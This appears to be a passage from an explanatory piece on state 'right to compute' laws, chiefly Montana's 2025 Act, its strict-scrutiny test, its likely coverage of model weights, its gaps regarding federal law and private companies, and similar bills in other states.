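Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The government must have no less restrictive way to achieve that interest. The Act's definition of computing resources includes hardware, algorithms and machine learning, so it almost certainly covers model weights.

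The Act allows some AI rules. Its examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. It also requires a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure. An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to shut those systems down.

A compulsory lock on every PC in Montana would probably fail the test, because it would restrict many harmless uses to prevent a few dangerous ones. A ban on one especially dangerous model might pass. Because the Act protects only lawful purposes, lawmakers could try to avoid the test by making it a crime to run certain models, but a court might not accept that. A later legislature could also repeal the Act.

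Similar proposals have had mixed results. R Street Institute's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* reports that the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for states, has published a right-to-compute bill almost identical to Montana's. Lawmakers have introduced bills in Ohio and South Dakota, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Thierer, who disputed Zittrain's fears about locked devices, says he has advocated a right to compute in a broad sense for 34 years.

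New Hampshire's House voted down a constitutional amendment in January 2026, according to LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026). The amendment would have created a right that was harder to repeal than Montana's. A separate bill for an ordinary statute went to "interim study" instead of becoming law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

Even where such laws pass, they leave two large gaps. Montana's Act binds only state and local government and doesn't override federal law, so Congress could still require a lock on every computer in the state. The Act also doesn't stop a company from locking its own products. If Apple blocked a model on iPhones after a private request from the federal government, an iPhone owner in Montana would have no claim against Apple under the Act.
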